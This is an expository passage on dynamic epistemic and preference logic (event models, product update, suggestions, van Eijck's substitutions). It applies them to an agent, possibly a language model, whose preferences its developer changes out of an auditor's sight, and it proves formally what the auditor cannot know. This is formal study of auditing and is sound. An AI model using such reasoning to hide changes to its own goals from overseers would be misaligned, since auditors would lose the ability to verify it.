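# Hidden preference change in event models: what an agent, its developer and an auditor can know

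## Possible worlds, preference orders and event models

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how knowledge changes when something happens. For example, if somebody makes an announcement, or opens a letter while another person looks on, we can work out what each of them knows afterwards, including what they know about each other's knowledge. Its models can also represent preferences and events that change them. The subject here is preference changes that some party fails to observe. That party may be an outsider or the agent whose preferences have changed.

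Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* founded epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge at a fixed moment, though according to *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009), Hintikka himself credits von Wright. Logics of changing knowledge followed in the late 1980s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki presented the idea on which most of what follows depends. They modelled events with the same kind of structure that logicians already used for situations, so that people can be unsure what is happening in the same way they can be unsure what is the case. They set the idea out in full in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1999), and in 2022 posted the version they had meant for a journal, *Logics for Epistemic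 Actions*, which they had mostly written in 2004. Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, added preferences by giving each agent a ranking of the possible worlds and letting events change it.

### Worlds, knowledge and belief

Baltag and colleagues begin their 2009 chapter with a very simple case of ignorance. Amina enters a room and sees a closed box. She knows that a coin lies flat inside it but not which face is up. Two descriptions of the room fit everything she knows, one with heads up and one with tails up. Logicians call these descriptions possible worlds and draw a line between them to show that Amina cannot tell them apart.

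An epistemic model M = (W, ∼, V) makes this exact. W is a non-empty set of possible worlds. For each agent i there is a relation ∼ᵢ linking the worlds that i cannot tell apart. The valuation V fixes, for every atom (a basic statement such as "the coin lies heads up"), the worlds at which it is true. Knowledge is then truth in all the worlds the agent cannot rule out:

- Kᵢφ ("i knows that φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v with w ∼ᵢ v.

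At the heads world, the coin lies heads up. Amina does not know this, because she has a link to the tails world, where it is false. She does know that the coin shows one face or the other, since that holds at both worlds. To know *whether* φ is to know φ or to know its negation. Amina does not know whether the coin shows heads until she opens the box, which removes the tails world from the model.

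The relation ∼ᵢ is normally an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into cells, and the agent cannot distinguish between worlds in the same cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) matches properties of the relation with properties of knowledge. Reflexivity (every world has a link to itself) means that whatever an agent knows is true. Transitivity means that agents know what they know, and the Euclidean property (if w has links to both v and u, then v has a link to u) means that they know what they do not know. An equivalence relation has all three properties.

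This assumes a lot about any agent. The clause for Kᵢ also makes agents logically omniscient, since they know every consequence of what they know, including extremely long theorems. Baltag and colleagues concede that real people are nothing like this, but defend the idealisation as useful. They argue that in a game or a war it is safer to assume that an opponent already knows everything they could possibly know, because a plan that works against such an opponent also works against one who knows less. They add that when reasoning about one's own knowledge or an ally's, it is safer to allow for failures of introspection. An auditor planning for an uncooperative agent therefore has a reason to accept the idealisation, while an agent wondering how well it knows its own preferences has a reason to distrust it.

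Belief differs from knowledge in that it can be false, so it needs a relation that can point away from the actual world. Suppose that before Bao joins Amina in the room, somebody outside the door privately tells him that the coin lies heads up. Amina takes it for granted that he is as ignorant as she is. One-way arrows now replace the two-way links. From the actual world, Amina's arrows lead only to worlds in which Bao does not know about the coin:

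- Bᵢφ ("i believes that φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world to which an arrow for i leads from w.

Amina therefore wrongly believes that Bao does not know. Her arrows are no longer reflexive, but they are still transitive and Euclidean. They are also serial, meaning that every world has at least one arrow leaving it, so her beliefs are consistent. Models are usually called S5 when every relation is an equivalence relation, and KD45 when every relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2018, *Arrow Update Synthesis*).

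Bao's story also shows that two different worlds can have the same facts. The coin is heads up in the actual world and in one of the worlds Amina considers possible. These two worlds differ only in what Bao knows, which is represented by the arrows that leave them.

### Preference orders

Preference logic studies comparisons such as "better", "equally good" and "at least as good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces it to books by Halldén (1957) and von Wright (1963), who looked for formal principles governing the word "better". Later logicians compared possible worlds, and van Benthem and Liu follow them.

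A preference order for agent i is a reflexive and transitive relation ⪯ᵢ on the worlds, where w ⪯ᵢ v means that v is at least as good as w for i. If w ⪯ᵢ v holds and v ⪯ᵢ w does not, i strictly prefers v. If both hold, i is indifferent. If neither holds, the two worlds are incomparable for i. Van Benthem and Liu deliberately allow incomparable worlds. Someone who cannot weigh two outcomes against each other is in a different position from someone who has weighed them and found them equal. For games with numerical payoffs, however, one may well want to exclude incomparability.

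An epistemic preference model M = (W, ∼, ⪯, V) is an epistemic model with one preference order for each agent. The language gains an operator ⟨pref⟩ᵢ, where ⟨pref⟩ᵢφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at some world that is at least as good as w for i. Van Benthem and Liu warn against carelessly reading this as "i prefers φ", because requiring φ at one world at least as good as w seems too weak for preference, and requiring it at all such worlds seems much too strong.

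People usually have preferences between options rather than complete worlds, and each option corresponds to a set of worlds. Suppose somebody ranks hot tea above hot coffee, hot coffee above cold tea, and cold tea above cold coffee. On one reading, this person prefers tea to coffee because for every world with coffee there is a better world with tea. A stricter reading requires every world with tea to be better than every world with coffee, so the preference fails because cold tea ranks below hot coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M*, a supplement on preference dynamics, lists eight such readings, all definable from the ranking of worlds with a few extra operators. What follows holds for any of these readings, as long as the same one is used throughout.

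Let A be an agent with two options a and b, and let the atom g stand for "A prefers a to b". Suppose g is true at world w and false at world v, and A cannot tell the two worlds apart. Then K_A g ("A knows that g") is false at w, because A has a link from w to v, where g is false. So A can prefer a to b without knowing that it does. A cannot know that it prefers a to b unless it does, because only truths can be known.

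One might object that this settles the matter by fiat, since g is only a letter and could equally have stood for the face of a coin. Van Benthem and Liu have an example that uses the preference order itself. An agent does not know whether it is asleep or awake, and it ranks being asleep above being awake. Let φ be "the agent is asleep". Then ⟨pref⟩φ is true at the waking world, because the sleeping world is better, and at the sleeping world, because every world is at least as good as itself. Since ⟨pref⟩φ is true at both worlds, the agent knows it. Then somebody suggests that waking life is not so bad, and the agent stops ranking sleep above waking. This is a preference upgrade, an operation that changes the order but not the facts. ⟨pref⟩φ is still true at the sleeping world but is now false at the waking world. Because the agent cannot tell which world it is in, an agent that is in fact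 asleep still prefers sleep in this sense but no longer knows that it does.

Such knowledge would be guaranteed by the principle ⟨pref⟩ᵢφ → Kᵢ⟨pref⟩ᵢφ, which van Benthem and Liu consider. It is the positive half of preference introspection (the negative half concerns knowing what one does *not* prefer). They show that it holds for every φ exactly when, for all worlds s, t and u, if s ⪯ᵢ t and s ∼ᵢ u then u ⪯ᵢ t. This condition requires the agent to be indifferent between any two worlds that it cannot tell apart. If t is s itself, then s ⪯ᵢ t always holds, so any world u that the agent cannot tell from s must satisfy u ⪯ᵢ s, and by the symmetry of ∼ᵢ the converse must hold too. The sleeper did not meet this condition even before anyone made a suggestion. It knew that it satisfied ⟨pref⟩φ for "asleep", but for "awake" the formula held only at the waking world. This is some reason to think that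 ⟨pref⟩ᵢφ is a poor translation of "i prefers φ" when i is uncertain where it is. Van Benthem and Liu find introspection plausible in some settings but leave it out of their basic system.

### Event models and product update

Opening the box removed a world from Amina's model. Removing worlds is enough for events that everybody observes, but not for events that only some people observe, because an onlooker who is unsure what happened may have more possibilities to consider than before. Baltag and colleagues introduced event models, also called action models, in 1998 to handle such events.

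An event model E = (E, ∼, pre) has a non-empty set of possible events, a relation ∼ᵢ for each agent i linking the events that i cannot tell apart, and a function pre that assigns each event a precondition, a formula that must be true at a world for the event to occur there. It resembles an epistemic model, with events in place of worlds and preconditions in place of a valuation.

Product update combines the two. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, still define it in essentially the original way. Given M and E, the updated model M × E has these parts:

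- Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that w is a world of M, e is an event of E, and pre(e) is true at w.
- (w, e) ∼ᵢ (v, f) if and only if w ∼ᵢ v in M and e ∼ᵢ f in E.
- An atom is true at (w, e) if and only if it was true at w.

The second clause determines which worlds an agent can tell apart after the event. As *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) explains, the agent can tell two worlds apart if it could already do so before the event, or if it can tell what happened in one from what happened in the other. Baltag and colleagues state the underlying assumption that an agent's uncertainty about the situation is independent of its uncertainty about the event, except that the preconditions exclude impossible combinations. If all the relations in M and E are equivalence relations, so are those in M × E, and so an agent that could introspect on its knowledge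 before the event can still do so after it.

Formulas of the form [E, e]φ express what an event brings about. Such a formula is true at w if φ is true at (w, e) in the updated model, and trivially true if the precondition of e fails at w.

### A letter that may or may not have been read

Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi work through a small case adapted from a textbook. Neither Anne nor Bob knows whether p is true, but a letter on the table contains the answer. Bob leaves the room, and when he comes back he cannot tell whether Anne has read the letter.

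The initial model has two worlds, w where p is true and v where p is false, and both Anne and Bob have a link between them. The event model has three events:

- *unread*: Anne leaves the letter alone. The precondition is a tautology, so this can happen anywhere.
- *read-p*: Anne reads the letter and learns p. The precondition is p.
- *read-not-p*: Anne reads the letter and learns that p is false. The precondition is the negation of p.

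Anne knows what she did and what she read, so for her each of the three events is linked only to itself. For Bob, all three are linked.

Two worlds and three events make six pairs. The preconditions exclude (w, read-not-p) and (v, read-p), since Anne cannot learn a falsehood from an accurate letter. The remaining four pairs are the new worlds, and the second clause of product update gives the links between them, leaving aside each world's link to itself.

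| World | Is p true? | Anne cannot tell it from | Bob cannot tell it from | Does Anne know whether p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w, unread) | yes | (v, unread) | the other three | no |
| (w, read-p) | yes | no other world | the other three | yes |
| (v, unread) | no | (w, unread) | the other three | no |
| (v, read-not-p) | no | no other world | the other three | yes |

Suppose Anne did read the letter and p is true, so the actual world is (w, read-p). Anne knows p. Bob does not know p, and he considers it possible that Anne still doesn't know whether p is true. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, who use the same story, write this as K_a p ∧ ¬K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p), up to notation. Bob has the same uncertainty at all four worlds, so Anne knows that he has it, and Bob knows that she knows.

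Suppose instead that Anne left the letter alone, so that the actual world is (w, unread). Anne has learned nothing. Before Bob went out, he knew that Anne did not know whether p. This is still true, but he no longer knows it, because she could have read the letter without his observing it.

Bob at least suspects that Anne may have read the letter. If he were certain that nobody had touched it, his links would become arrows, all leading to *unread*, and he would have a false belief if Anne read it. Baltag and colleagues found a problem with events of this kind in 1999. In their example, two children confer while a third sleeps, and afterwards the sleeper does not consider the actual world possible. Similarly, suppose Anne secretly reads the letter while Bob is certain that nobody has, and then announces that she knows whether p. The announcement deletes both worlds in which she left it unread.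 Bob's arrows reached only those worlds, so he now considers no world possible, and by the clause for belief he believes everything, including contradictions. Baltag and colleagues took such anomalies as a reason to study suspicion. Another remedy is to rank the worlds by how likely the agent takes them to be, in a plausibility order, so that Bob can fall back on less likely worlds when his first assumption fails.

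### An agent, its developer and an auditor

The remaining sections share an example with three parties. A is an agent that chooses between a and b. D is the developer who made A and can alter it. U is an auditor who examines A from outside. A might be a language model that D trains, though the logic would be the same if A were a person. As before, the atom g stands for "A prefers a to b".

At the start there is a single world, where g is true, so all three parties know that A prefers a. Then either the event *change* occurs, which makes g false, or the event *nothing* occurs, which leaves everything as it was. Product update as defined above copies every atom from the old world to the new one, so *change* needs a postcondition, the part of an event that specifies which facts it alters. Baltag and colleagues mentioned such an addition in 1999 but left it out for simplicity, and the Stanford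 Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers it in *Appendix G*. *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* describes a scenario with the same structure, in which Bill watches Anne look at a coin he cannot see and considers it possible that she has flipped it to tails.

The updated model has two worlds, one where A still prefers a and one where it does not. Who knows which world is actual depends entirely on the links between the two events. A party that can tell *change* from *nothing* knows afterwards whether g. For a party that cannot tell them apart, the change is a hidden change, and that party no longer knows whether A prefers a, even if *nothing* occurred. The links also determine what each party knows about the others, as they did for Anne and Bob. The modeller has to choose the links, and the choice is not mechanical. Baltag and colleagues report that it took them several attempts to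 arrive at their event model for a conference that one outsider openly suspects.

This set-up uses the atom g as a stopgap to stand for A's preference ranking. The atom can be true at one world and false at another, but an epistemic preference model, by definition, gives A one preference order for the whole model. It is not obvious how A could be uncertain about a ranking that is the same at every world A might be in. Using g makes the subject's two questions easy to state. What can A know about an event that may have changed A's preferences? What can D and U know about A, and about each other, once such an event may have occurred?

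## Preference changes that everyone observes

So far the atom g has represented A's preferences, but an event can also change the preference order itself. Van Benthem and Liu begin with a suggestion that everybody hears. Someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, and then a friend says "Let's take a trip!" If this person accepts the suggestion, they no longer consider staying at home as good as taking the trip.

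### Suggestions

Van Benthem and Liu write ♯φ for the suggestion that φ. It leaves the worlds, the facts and all the knowledge links as they were, and replaces each preference order ⪯ with a new one:

- w ⪯* v if and only if w ⪯ v, except where φ is true at w and false at v.

Since w ⪯ v means that v is at least as good as w, ♯φ removes every link by which a not-φ world counts as at least as good as a φ world. It never adds a link. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the better world first, so its links run the other way, but it deletes the same ones.)

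With one world for the trip and one for home, there are four cases. Let p be "the person takes the trip".

| Before ♯p | Link that ♯p removes | After ♯p |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | home is at least as good as the trip | Strictly prefers the trip |
| Strictly prefers home | home is at least as good as the trip | Cannot compare them |
| Strictly prefers the trip | none | Strictly prefers the trip |
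| Cannot compare them | none | Cannot compare them |

The new relation is still a preference order. It is reflexive because φ cannot be both true and false at one world, so ♯φ never removes a world's link to itself. To show that it is transitive, suppose that the links from s to t and from t to u survive but ♯φ removes the link from s to u. Then φ is true at s and false at u. If φ is true at t, ♯φ also removes the link from t to u. If φ is false at t, ♯φ also removes the link from s to t. Both cases contradict the assumption that these two links survive.

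The second row of the table shows that connectedness, the property that any two worlds are comparable, can fail. Two conflicting suggestions, ♯p followed by ♯¬p, have a similar effect because together they remove every link between p worlds and not-p worlds. Van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, concludes that a property of preference orders was already fragile if natural changes destroy it so easily, though some people regard the failure as a defect of the approach.

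A suggestion may therefore fail to produce the preference it recommends. For commands, van Benthem and Liu consider an operation that keeps the old links and adds one from every not-φ world to every φ world. This can break transitivity. Suppose somebody ranks staying home above a train trip, and a train trip above a car trip. After the command to take a trip, home is at least as good as the train (an old link) and the car is at least as good as home (a new link), yet the car is worse than the train. A third operation, which van Benthem writes ⇑φ, avoids the problem by placing all φ worlds above all not-φ worlds and keeping the old order within each group. The train then comes first, the car second and home last.

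### Reduction axioms

Let [♯φ]ψ mean that ψ is true once ♯φ has changed the orders, and let [∀]ψ mean that ψ is true at every world of the model. Van Benthem and Liu's axioms for suggestions are then, up to notation:

- [♯φ]p ↔ p, for any atom p
- [♯φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[♯φ]ψ
- [♯φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([♯φ]ψ ∧ [♯φ]χ)
- [♯φ]Kᵢψ ↔ Kᵢ[♯φ]ψ
- [♯φ]⟨pref⟩ᵢψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ[♯φ]ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ(φ ∧ [♯φ]ψ)
- [♯φ][∀]ψ ↔ [∀][♯φ]ψ

These are reduction axioms. Each equates a statement about what holds after the suggestion (on the left) with a statement about the model before it (on the right). The negation axiom holds because a suggestion can be made at any world and has exactly one result.

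The preference axiom is the only one in which the change to the order appears, and we can derive it from the definition of ♯φ. Van Benthem and Liu borrow the notation of propositional dynamic logic, a logic of computer programs. Let R be the instruction to move along a preference link. The test ?φ means "stay where you are if φ is true, and otherwise fail", a semicolon means "and then", and ∪ offers a choice. A link survives ♯φ exactly if it starts at a not-φ world or ends at a φ world, so the new relation is

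(?¬φ; R) ∪ (R; ?φ).

Now [♯φ]⟨pref⟩ᵢψ is true at w if some surviving link leads from w to a world where ψ will be true after the suggestion. In other words, one can follow the program above from w to a world where [♯φ]ψ is already true. The ordinary laws for choice, sequence and tests do the rest:

1. [♯φ]⟨pref⟩ᵢψ
2. ↔ ⟨(?¬φ; R) ∪ (R; ?φ)⟩[♯φ]ψ
3. ↔ ⟨?¬φ; R⟩[♯φ]ψ ∨ ⟨R; ?φ⟩[♯φ]ψ
4. ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ[♯φ]ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ(φ ∧ [♯φ]ψ)

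We can check this with the person who was indifferent, by asking whether home is still at least as good from the standpoint of the trip world. Here both φ and p are "takes the trip" and ψ is ¬p. The first disjunct is false because p is true at the trip world. The second is false because it requires a world where p is both true and false. So home is no longer at least as good, which agrees with the table.

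The only property of ♯φ that the derivation used is that a program defines the new relation. The same method therefore yields axioms for any change of order that a program can define with tests, sequence and choice but without loops. This includes ⇑φ if the program may also jump to an arbitrary world.

A logic is complete if its axioms prove every valid formula, and decidable if some procedure determines, for any formula, whether it is valid. The reduction axioms give the logic of suggestions both properties by translating its formulas into the language without [♯φ]. For instance, [♯p]Kᵢ⟨pref⟩ᵢp means that after the suggestion that p, agent i knows that some p world is at least as good as their own. The knowledge axiom turns this formula into Kᵢ[♯p]⟨pref⟩ᵢp. The preference axiom, followed by the one for atoms, turns that into Kᵢ((¬p ∧ ⟨pref⟩ᵢp) ∨ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ(p ∧ p)), which is equivalent to Kᵢ⟨pref⟩ᵢp.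 So the agent knows this after the suggestion exactly if they knew it before.

If a formula contains several suggestions, one starts with the innermost and works outwards, so every formula has an equivalent without suggestions. If the original is valid, so is its translation. The logic without suggestions proves the translation, because that logic is complete, and the reduction axioms then lead back to the original. Decidability carries over in the same way, though the translation may be very long, since the preference axiom copies [♯φ]ψ twice. The axioms of the logic without suggestions, which van Benthem and Liu spell out in a longer version of their paper, are the standard ones for reflexive and transitive relations (for preference) and for equivalence relations (for knowledge and for [∀]), plus the principle that whatever is true at every world is true at those an agent considers possible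 and at those it finds at least as good.

This is the usual way to build a dynamic epistemic logic. *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2010) describes the same three steps for logics of belief: choose a static logic, add dynamic operators, and find the reduction axioms. It also points out that the dynamic language cannot express anything the static one could not.

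Van Benthem and Liu call their system dynamic epistemic upgrade logic. It also includes public announcements, which cut an agent's knowledge links between φ worlds and not-φ worlds instead of deleting worlds, so the system can represent regret. If a friend suggests a trip and then announces that it is off, the would-be traveller knows there will be no trip but can still rank the world with the trip above the actual one.

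We can also calculate how preferences between options change. The tea drinker ranks hot tea highest, and every coffee world has a tea world that is at least as good. After somebody suggests coffee, the preference axiom implies that this preference for tea survives only if every coffee world has a world at least as good with both tea and coffee. No world has both, so the preference is lost. But the tea drinker doesn't come to prefer coffee either, because no coffee world is at least as good as the one with hot tea.

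Some preference changes leave the order of worlds alone. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, discusses Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the first when they read about survivors, and the second when they read about deaths. On Chang's account, they rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, but the survival wording makes them compare the worst outcomes and the death wording makes them compare the best. Chang proves that one cannot reduce such a change to a change in the order of worlds. An operation like ♯φ therefore covers only changes in how somebody ranks outcomes, on the assumption that the way they derive preferences between options from that ranking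 stays the same.

### What the knowledge axiom assumes

According to the knowledge axiom, [♯φ]Kᵢψ ↔ Kᵢ[♯φ]ψ, an agent i knows ψ after the upgrade exactly if i knew beforehand that ψ would be true after it. This holds because the upgrade does not change the knowledge links. The agent therefore considers the same worlds possible as before, and knows ψ afterwards exactly if ψ is then true at all of them. But the upgrade changes the preference order across the whole model, so it has taken effect at each of these worlds. None of them represents a situation in which the upgrade did not happen, so i cannot be uncertain whether it did.

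This has odd consequences for A, D and U. Suppose that A has b, that all three know this, and that A would rather have a. The model has two worlds, one where A has a and one where it has b, with no knowledge links between them. D now applies ♯b to A, which removes the link that made having a at least as good as having b. (Van Benthem and Liu define ♯b so that it changes every agent's order. To change only A's, we can restrict the deletion to ⪯_A, and the knowledge axiom stays the same.) The change makes ⟨pref⟩_A a, which was true at the actual world, false there. U considers only this world possible, so K_U[♯b]¬⟨pref⟩_A a was true before the change. By the axiom, U knows after the change that A no longer finds having a at least as good as having b. Applying the axiom twice, we find that D knows that U knows this, and we can continue to any depth.

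The upgrade gives the same result whether or not U was present. If D altered A at night and told nobody, U should still believe that A prefers a, but the upgraded model has no world where A does. The axiom is correct for a suggestion that everyone hears, which is the only kind ♯φ can describe. By contrast, when Bob came back to the room with the letter, what he knew depended on all three events that he could not tell apart.

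Having everyone observe a preference change does not guarantee that the agent knows its own preferences either. For example, the sleeper heard the suggestion that waking life is not so bad and still lost some knowledge of its preferences.

### Events that carry preferences

To combine preference change with events that agents observe differently, van Benthem and Liu return to event models and give each agent a preference order over the events as well as the worlds. The orders then combine in the same way as the knowledge links do in product update:

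- (w, e) ⪯ᵢ (v, f) if and only if w ⪯ᵢ v and e ⪯ᵢ f.

This operation, called product upgrade, can represent somebody who cares how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. It can also reproduce ♯φ with just two events, *yes* and *no*. The event *yes* has precondition φ, *no* has precondition ¬φ, and the agent ranks *yes* strictly above *no*.

In the trip example, only (trip, yes) and (home, no) satisfy the preconditions. If the person was indifferent, the trip is still at least as good as home, because the trip was already at least as good and *yes* is at least as good as *no*. The reverse link disappears because *no* is not at least as good as *yes*. Links between two φ worlds or between two not-φ worlds remain, because every event is at least as good as itself.

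The two-event model matches ♯φ only if we drop the impossible pairs, as ordinary product update does. Van Benthem and Liu keep these pairs in the model so that agents can regret options that did not come about. With the pairs kept, (trip, yes) has a link to the impossible pair (home, yes), so staying at home still counts as at least as good as the trip.

The events *yes* and *no* belong to the same suggestion, and the truth of φ determines which one occurs. The agent cannot tell them apart, because otherwise it would learn from the suggestion whether φ is true. This uncertainty is about φ, not about whether the suggestion was made, so it does not represent a hidden change. To represent an agent who may have missed the suggestion, we would need another event in which nobody made it.

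Van Benthem and Liu state that this richer logic also has a complete set of reduction axioms, but they do not write them out, calling it a routine exercise. Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, a dissertation that includes the same material, leaves them out too. For finite event models without impossible pairs, the preference axiom is indeed easy to find. Write ⟨E, e⟩ψ for "e can occur, and ψ is true afterwards". From the product rule we get

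⟨E, e⟩⟨pref⟩ᵢψ ↔ pre(e) ∧ ⋁ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ⟨E, f⟩ψ,

where the disjunction ranges over the events f that i finds at least as good as e. With the two events *yes* and *no*, this gives back the preference axiom for ♯φ.

Product upgrade can still only remove links between worlds, not add them, because one pair is at least as good as another only if its world was already at least as good as the other's. D could use it to stop A from preferring a to b, but not to make A prefer b to a. Attaching a preference substitution, which is an instruction for rebuilding the order, to each event removes this restriction.

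## Preference changes hidden from other agents

The idea of a preference substitution, an instruction for rebuilding an agent's preference order, comes from van Benthem and Liu. Van Eijck's *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision* (2008) developed it into a system, first for changes that everybody observes and then for events that agents observe differently.

### Substitutions that everyone observes

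A substitution is a list that pairs agents with programs. As before, let R_A be a step along one of A's preference links. Then

{A ↦ (?¬b; R_A) ∪ (R_A; ?b)}

is the suggestion that b, applied to A alone. To carry it out, we work out which worlds the program connects in the old model and make those connections A's new order. Agents missing from the list keep their old orders. The list {A ↦ R_D} gives A the preferences of D, which van Eijck calls submission to a guru.

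Programs may also contain loops, where π* means "follow π any number of times, or not at all". Loops can restore transitivity, which a command to take a trip can break, as we saw, by adding links from home to every trip. For somebody who publicly accepts p, van Eijck uses (R ∪ (?¬p; ∼; ?p))*, which adds links from not-p worlds to the p worlds the agent cannot tell from them, and then every further link that transitivity requires. These further links can change the person's preferences drastically. Suppose the person who ranked home above the train and the train above the car cannot tell which of the three worlds they are in. The car is now at least as good as home, and home was already at least as good as the train, so the car becomes at least as good as the train, and the person ends up indifferent between all three.

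Let [ρ]φ mean that φ is true after the substitution ρ, and let [π]φ mean that φ is true at every world to which the program π leads. Van Eijck's Theorem 3.1 states that the logic with these operators is complete. The proof uses reduction axioms again, and the important one is

[ρ][π]φ ↔ [F(π)][ρ]φ.

Here F rewrites the program π by replacing each R_i with the program that ρ assigns to i and each test ?ψ with ?[ρ]ψ. It leaves steps along knowledge links unchanged. Van Benthem and Liu's method covered programs without loops. Van Eijck can allow loops because his static logic already has them, along with a complete set of axioms.

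Loops can also express common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between A and U if it is true at every world reachable by any number of steps along either party's knowledge links. Baltag and colleagues use a language that has common knowledge but not arbitrary programs. They found that no equivalence of the usual kind covers common knowledge after an event, so they had to add a special rule of inference.

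However, Theorem 3.1 does not help with concealment. If π is a step along U's knowledge links, F leaves it unchanged and the axiom becomes [ρ]K_U φ ↔ K_U[ρ]φ. This is the same knowledge axiom that held for suggestions, and under it U again cannot be unsure whether the change took place.

### A substitution for each event

Later in the paper, van Eijck attaches a substitution to each event of an event model, alongside its precondition and postcondition. One event can then reverse A's order while another leaves it unchanged, and a party who cannot tell the two events apart will not know which order A has.

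In this part of the paper, though, the order ranks worlds by plausibility rather than by what an agent wants, and van Eijck defines both belief and knowledge from it. An agent believes whatever is true at the most plausible of the worlds it cannot tell apart, and it cannot tell two worlds apart exactly if it can compare them. We cannot simply reread this as an order of desirability, because an agent that knew it had b would then be unable to compare its situation with having a, and so could not wish it had a instead. Adopting somebody's tastes should also not make an agent lose knowledge, but on this reading it would do so in the guru example. Jan knows that Alexandru is drinking wine or beer, and Sonja thinks he is drinking tea. If Jan takes over Sonja's plausibility order, he no longer knows that the drink is alcoholic.

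Applying the construction to desirability therefore requires further changes. We again need a separate relation for knowledge, and the programs must be able to compare worlds that the agent can tell apart. We also have to decide how an agent ranks the outcomes of different events. Van Eijck's rule compares the events first and considers the old worlds only if the events tie. This is reasonable for plausibility, since new evidence should often override old opinions, but A has no obvious reason to prefer every outcome of one event to every outcome of another.

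In *General Dynamic Dynamic Logic*, Girard, Seligman and Liu provide a framework for making these choices. They take a copy of the model for each event, transform each copy by that event's own programs, then connect the copies with further programs. They intend the framework for preference logic as well as for knowledge and belief, although the private change they work through in detail is a change of belief. We can connect the copies for knowledge by the usual product rule and leave them unconnected for preference, so that A compares an outcome only with other outcomes of the same event.

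Girard and colleagues prove that their logic is complete and decidable by translating each statement about the new model into one about the old. A program with a loop may go from one copy to another and back, which complicates the translation, so they use finite automata to keep track of the current copy. They leave open whether a more direct translation exists. Van Eijck's paper has no completeness theorem for its combination of events and substitutions.

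### A change that the auditor does not observe

We return to the case in which everybody knows that A has b and would rather have a. Let w_a be the world where A has a, and w_b the one where it has b. D may now alter A so that it prefers b. The event *change* carries the substitution

{A ↦ (?b; R_A; ?b) ∪ (?¬b; R_A; ?¬b) ∪ (?¬b; G; ?b)},

where G means "jump to any world". This is the operation ⇑b, which places b worlds above the rest, restricted to A. The event *nothing* has an empty substitution. Both events can occur anywhere. A and D can tell them apart but U cannot. (Van Eijck imposes a constraint on events that the subject of the change cannot tell apart, but here the subject can.)

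The updated model has four worlds, and if D did alter A, the actual one is (w_b, change).

| World | A's ranking there | A and D cannot tell it from | U cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w_b, change) | b above a | no other world | (w_b, nothing) |
| (w_b, nothing) | a above b | no other world | (w_b, change) |
| (w_a, change) | b above a | no other world | (w_a, nothing) |
| (w_a, nothing) | a above b | no other world | (w_a, change) |

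Everybody knows that A has b, so nobody considers the last two worlds possible. The model still includes them because A ranks what it has against what it might have had.

At the actual world, (w_b, change), ⟨pref⟩_A a is false because no world with a is at least as good for A as this one. U also considers (w_b, nothing) possible, where ⟨pref⟩_A a is true, so U does not know whether A still finds a at least as good as b. A considers only the actual world possible, so A knows that ⟨pref⟩_A a is false and that U does not know whether it is. D has the same links as A and knows all this too.

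The formula ⟨pref⟩_A a would also be false if A could no longer compare a with b. Van Eijck's later language can rule this out because it has steps to less preferred worlds as well as more preferred ones. In this language, we can state that A ranks a below what it has, and the same check shows that A knows this and U does not.

A test for whether an agent prefers one option to another must compare only worlds that come from the same event. Earlier, the tea drinker counted as preferring tea if every coffee world in the model had a tea world at least as good. If we apply that test to a and b here, it fails at all four worlds, because no a-world is at least as good as (w_b, change). U would then know that A had stopped preferring a, even if D had done nothing.

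### Knowledge after a partly observed event

The knowledge axiom for events replaces the one for suggestions:

[E, e]Kᵢφ ↔ (pre(e) → ⋀ Kᵢ[E, f]φ),

where the conjunction ranges over every event f that i cannot tell from e, including e itself. Provided that e can occur, agent i knows φ after e exactly if, for every event that i cannot tell from e, i knew beforehand that this event would lead to φ.

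This follows from product update. After e at world w, agent i knows φ if φ is true at every pair (v, f) such that i cannot tell v from w, i cannot tell f from e, and f can occur at v. So for each such f, [E, f]φ must have been true at every world v that i considered possible, which means that i knew it. The substitutions don't affect this argument, because they change only preference links, not knowledge links. They matter only when we work out [E, f]φ.

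For the change to A, let φ be the statement that ⟨pref⟩_A a is false. A can tell *change* from *nothing*, so the conjunction for A has only one part, K_A[E, change]φ, which was true because A knew that it had b and that *change* would put b on top. U cannot tell the two events apart, so the conjunction for U has a second part, K_U[E, nothing]φ, which was false because *nothing* leaves A preferring a. So A knows φ afterwards and U does not.

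The axiom for suggestions, [♯φ]Kᵢψ ↔ Kᵢ[♯φ]ψ, is the special case with a single event that can occur anywhere. If we applied it to U here, we would check only the first part and wrongly conclude that U knew about the change. A public announcement is also a single event, but it has the precondition that what is announced is true. So Baltag and colleagues give the axiom [!φ]Kψ ↔ (φ → K[!φ]ψ), where !φ is the announcement that φ.

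### How much the auditor suspects

By giving U different links between events, we can represent different degrees of concealment.

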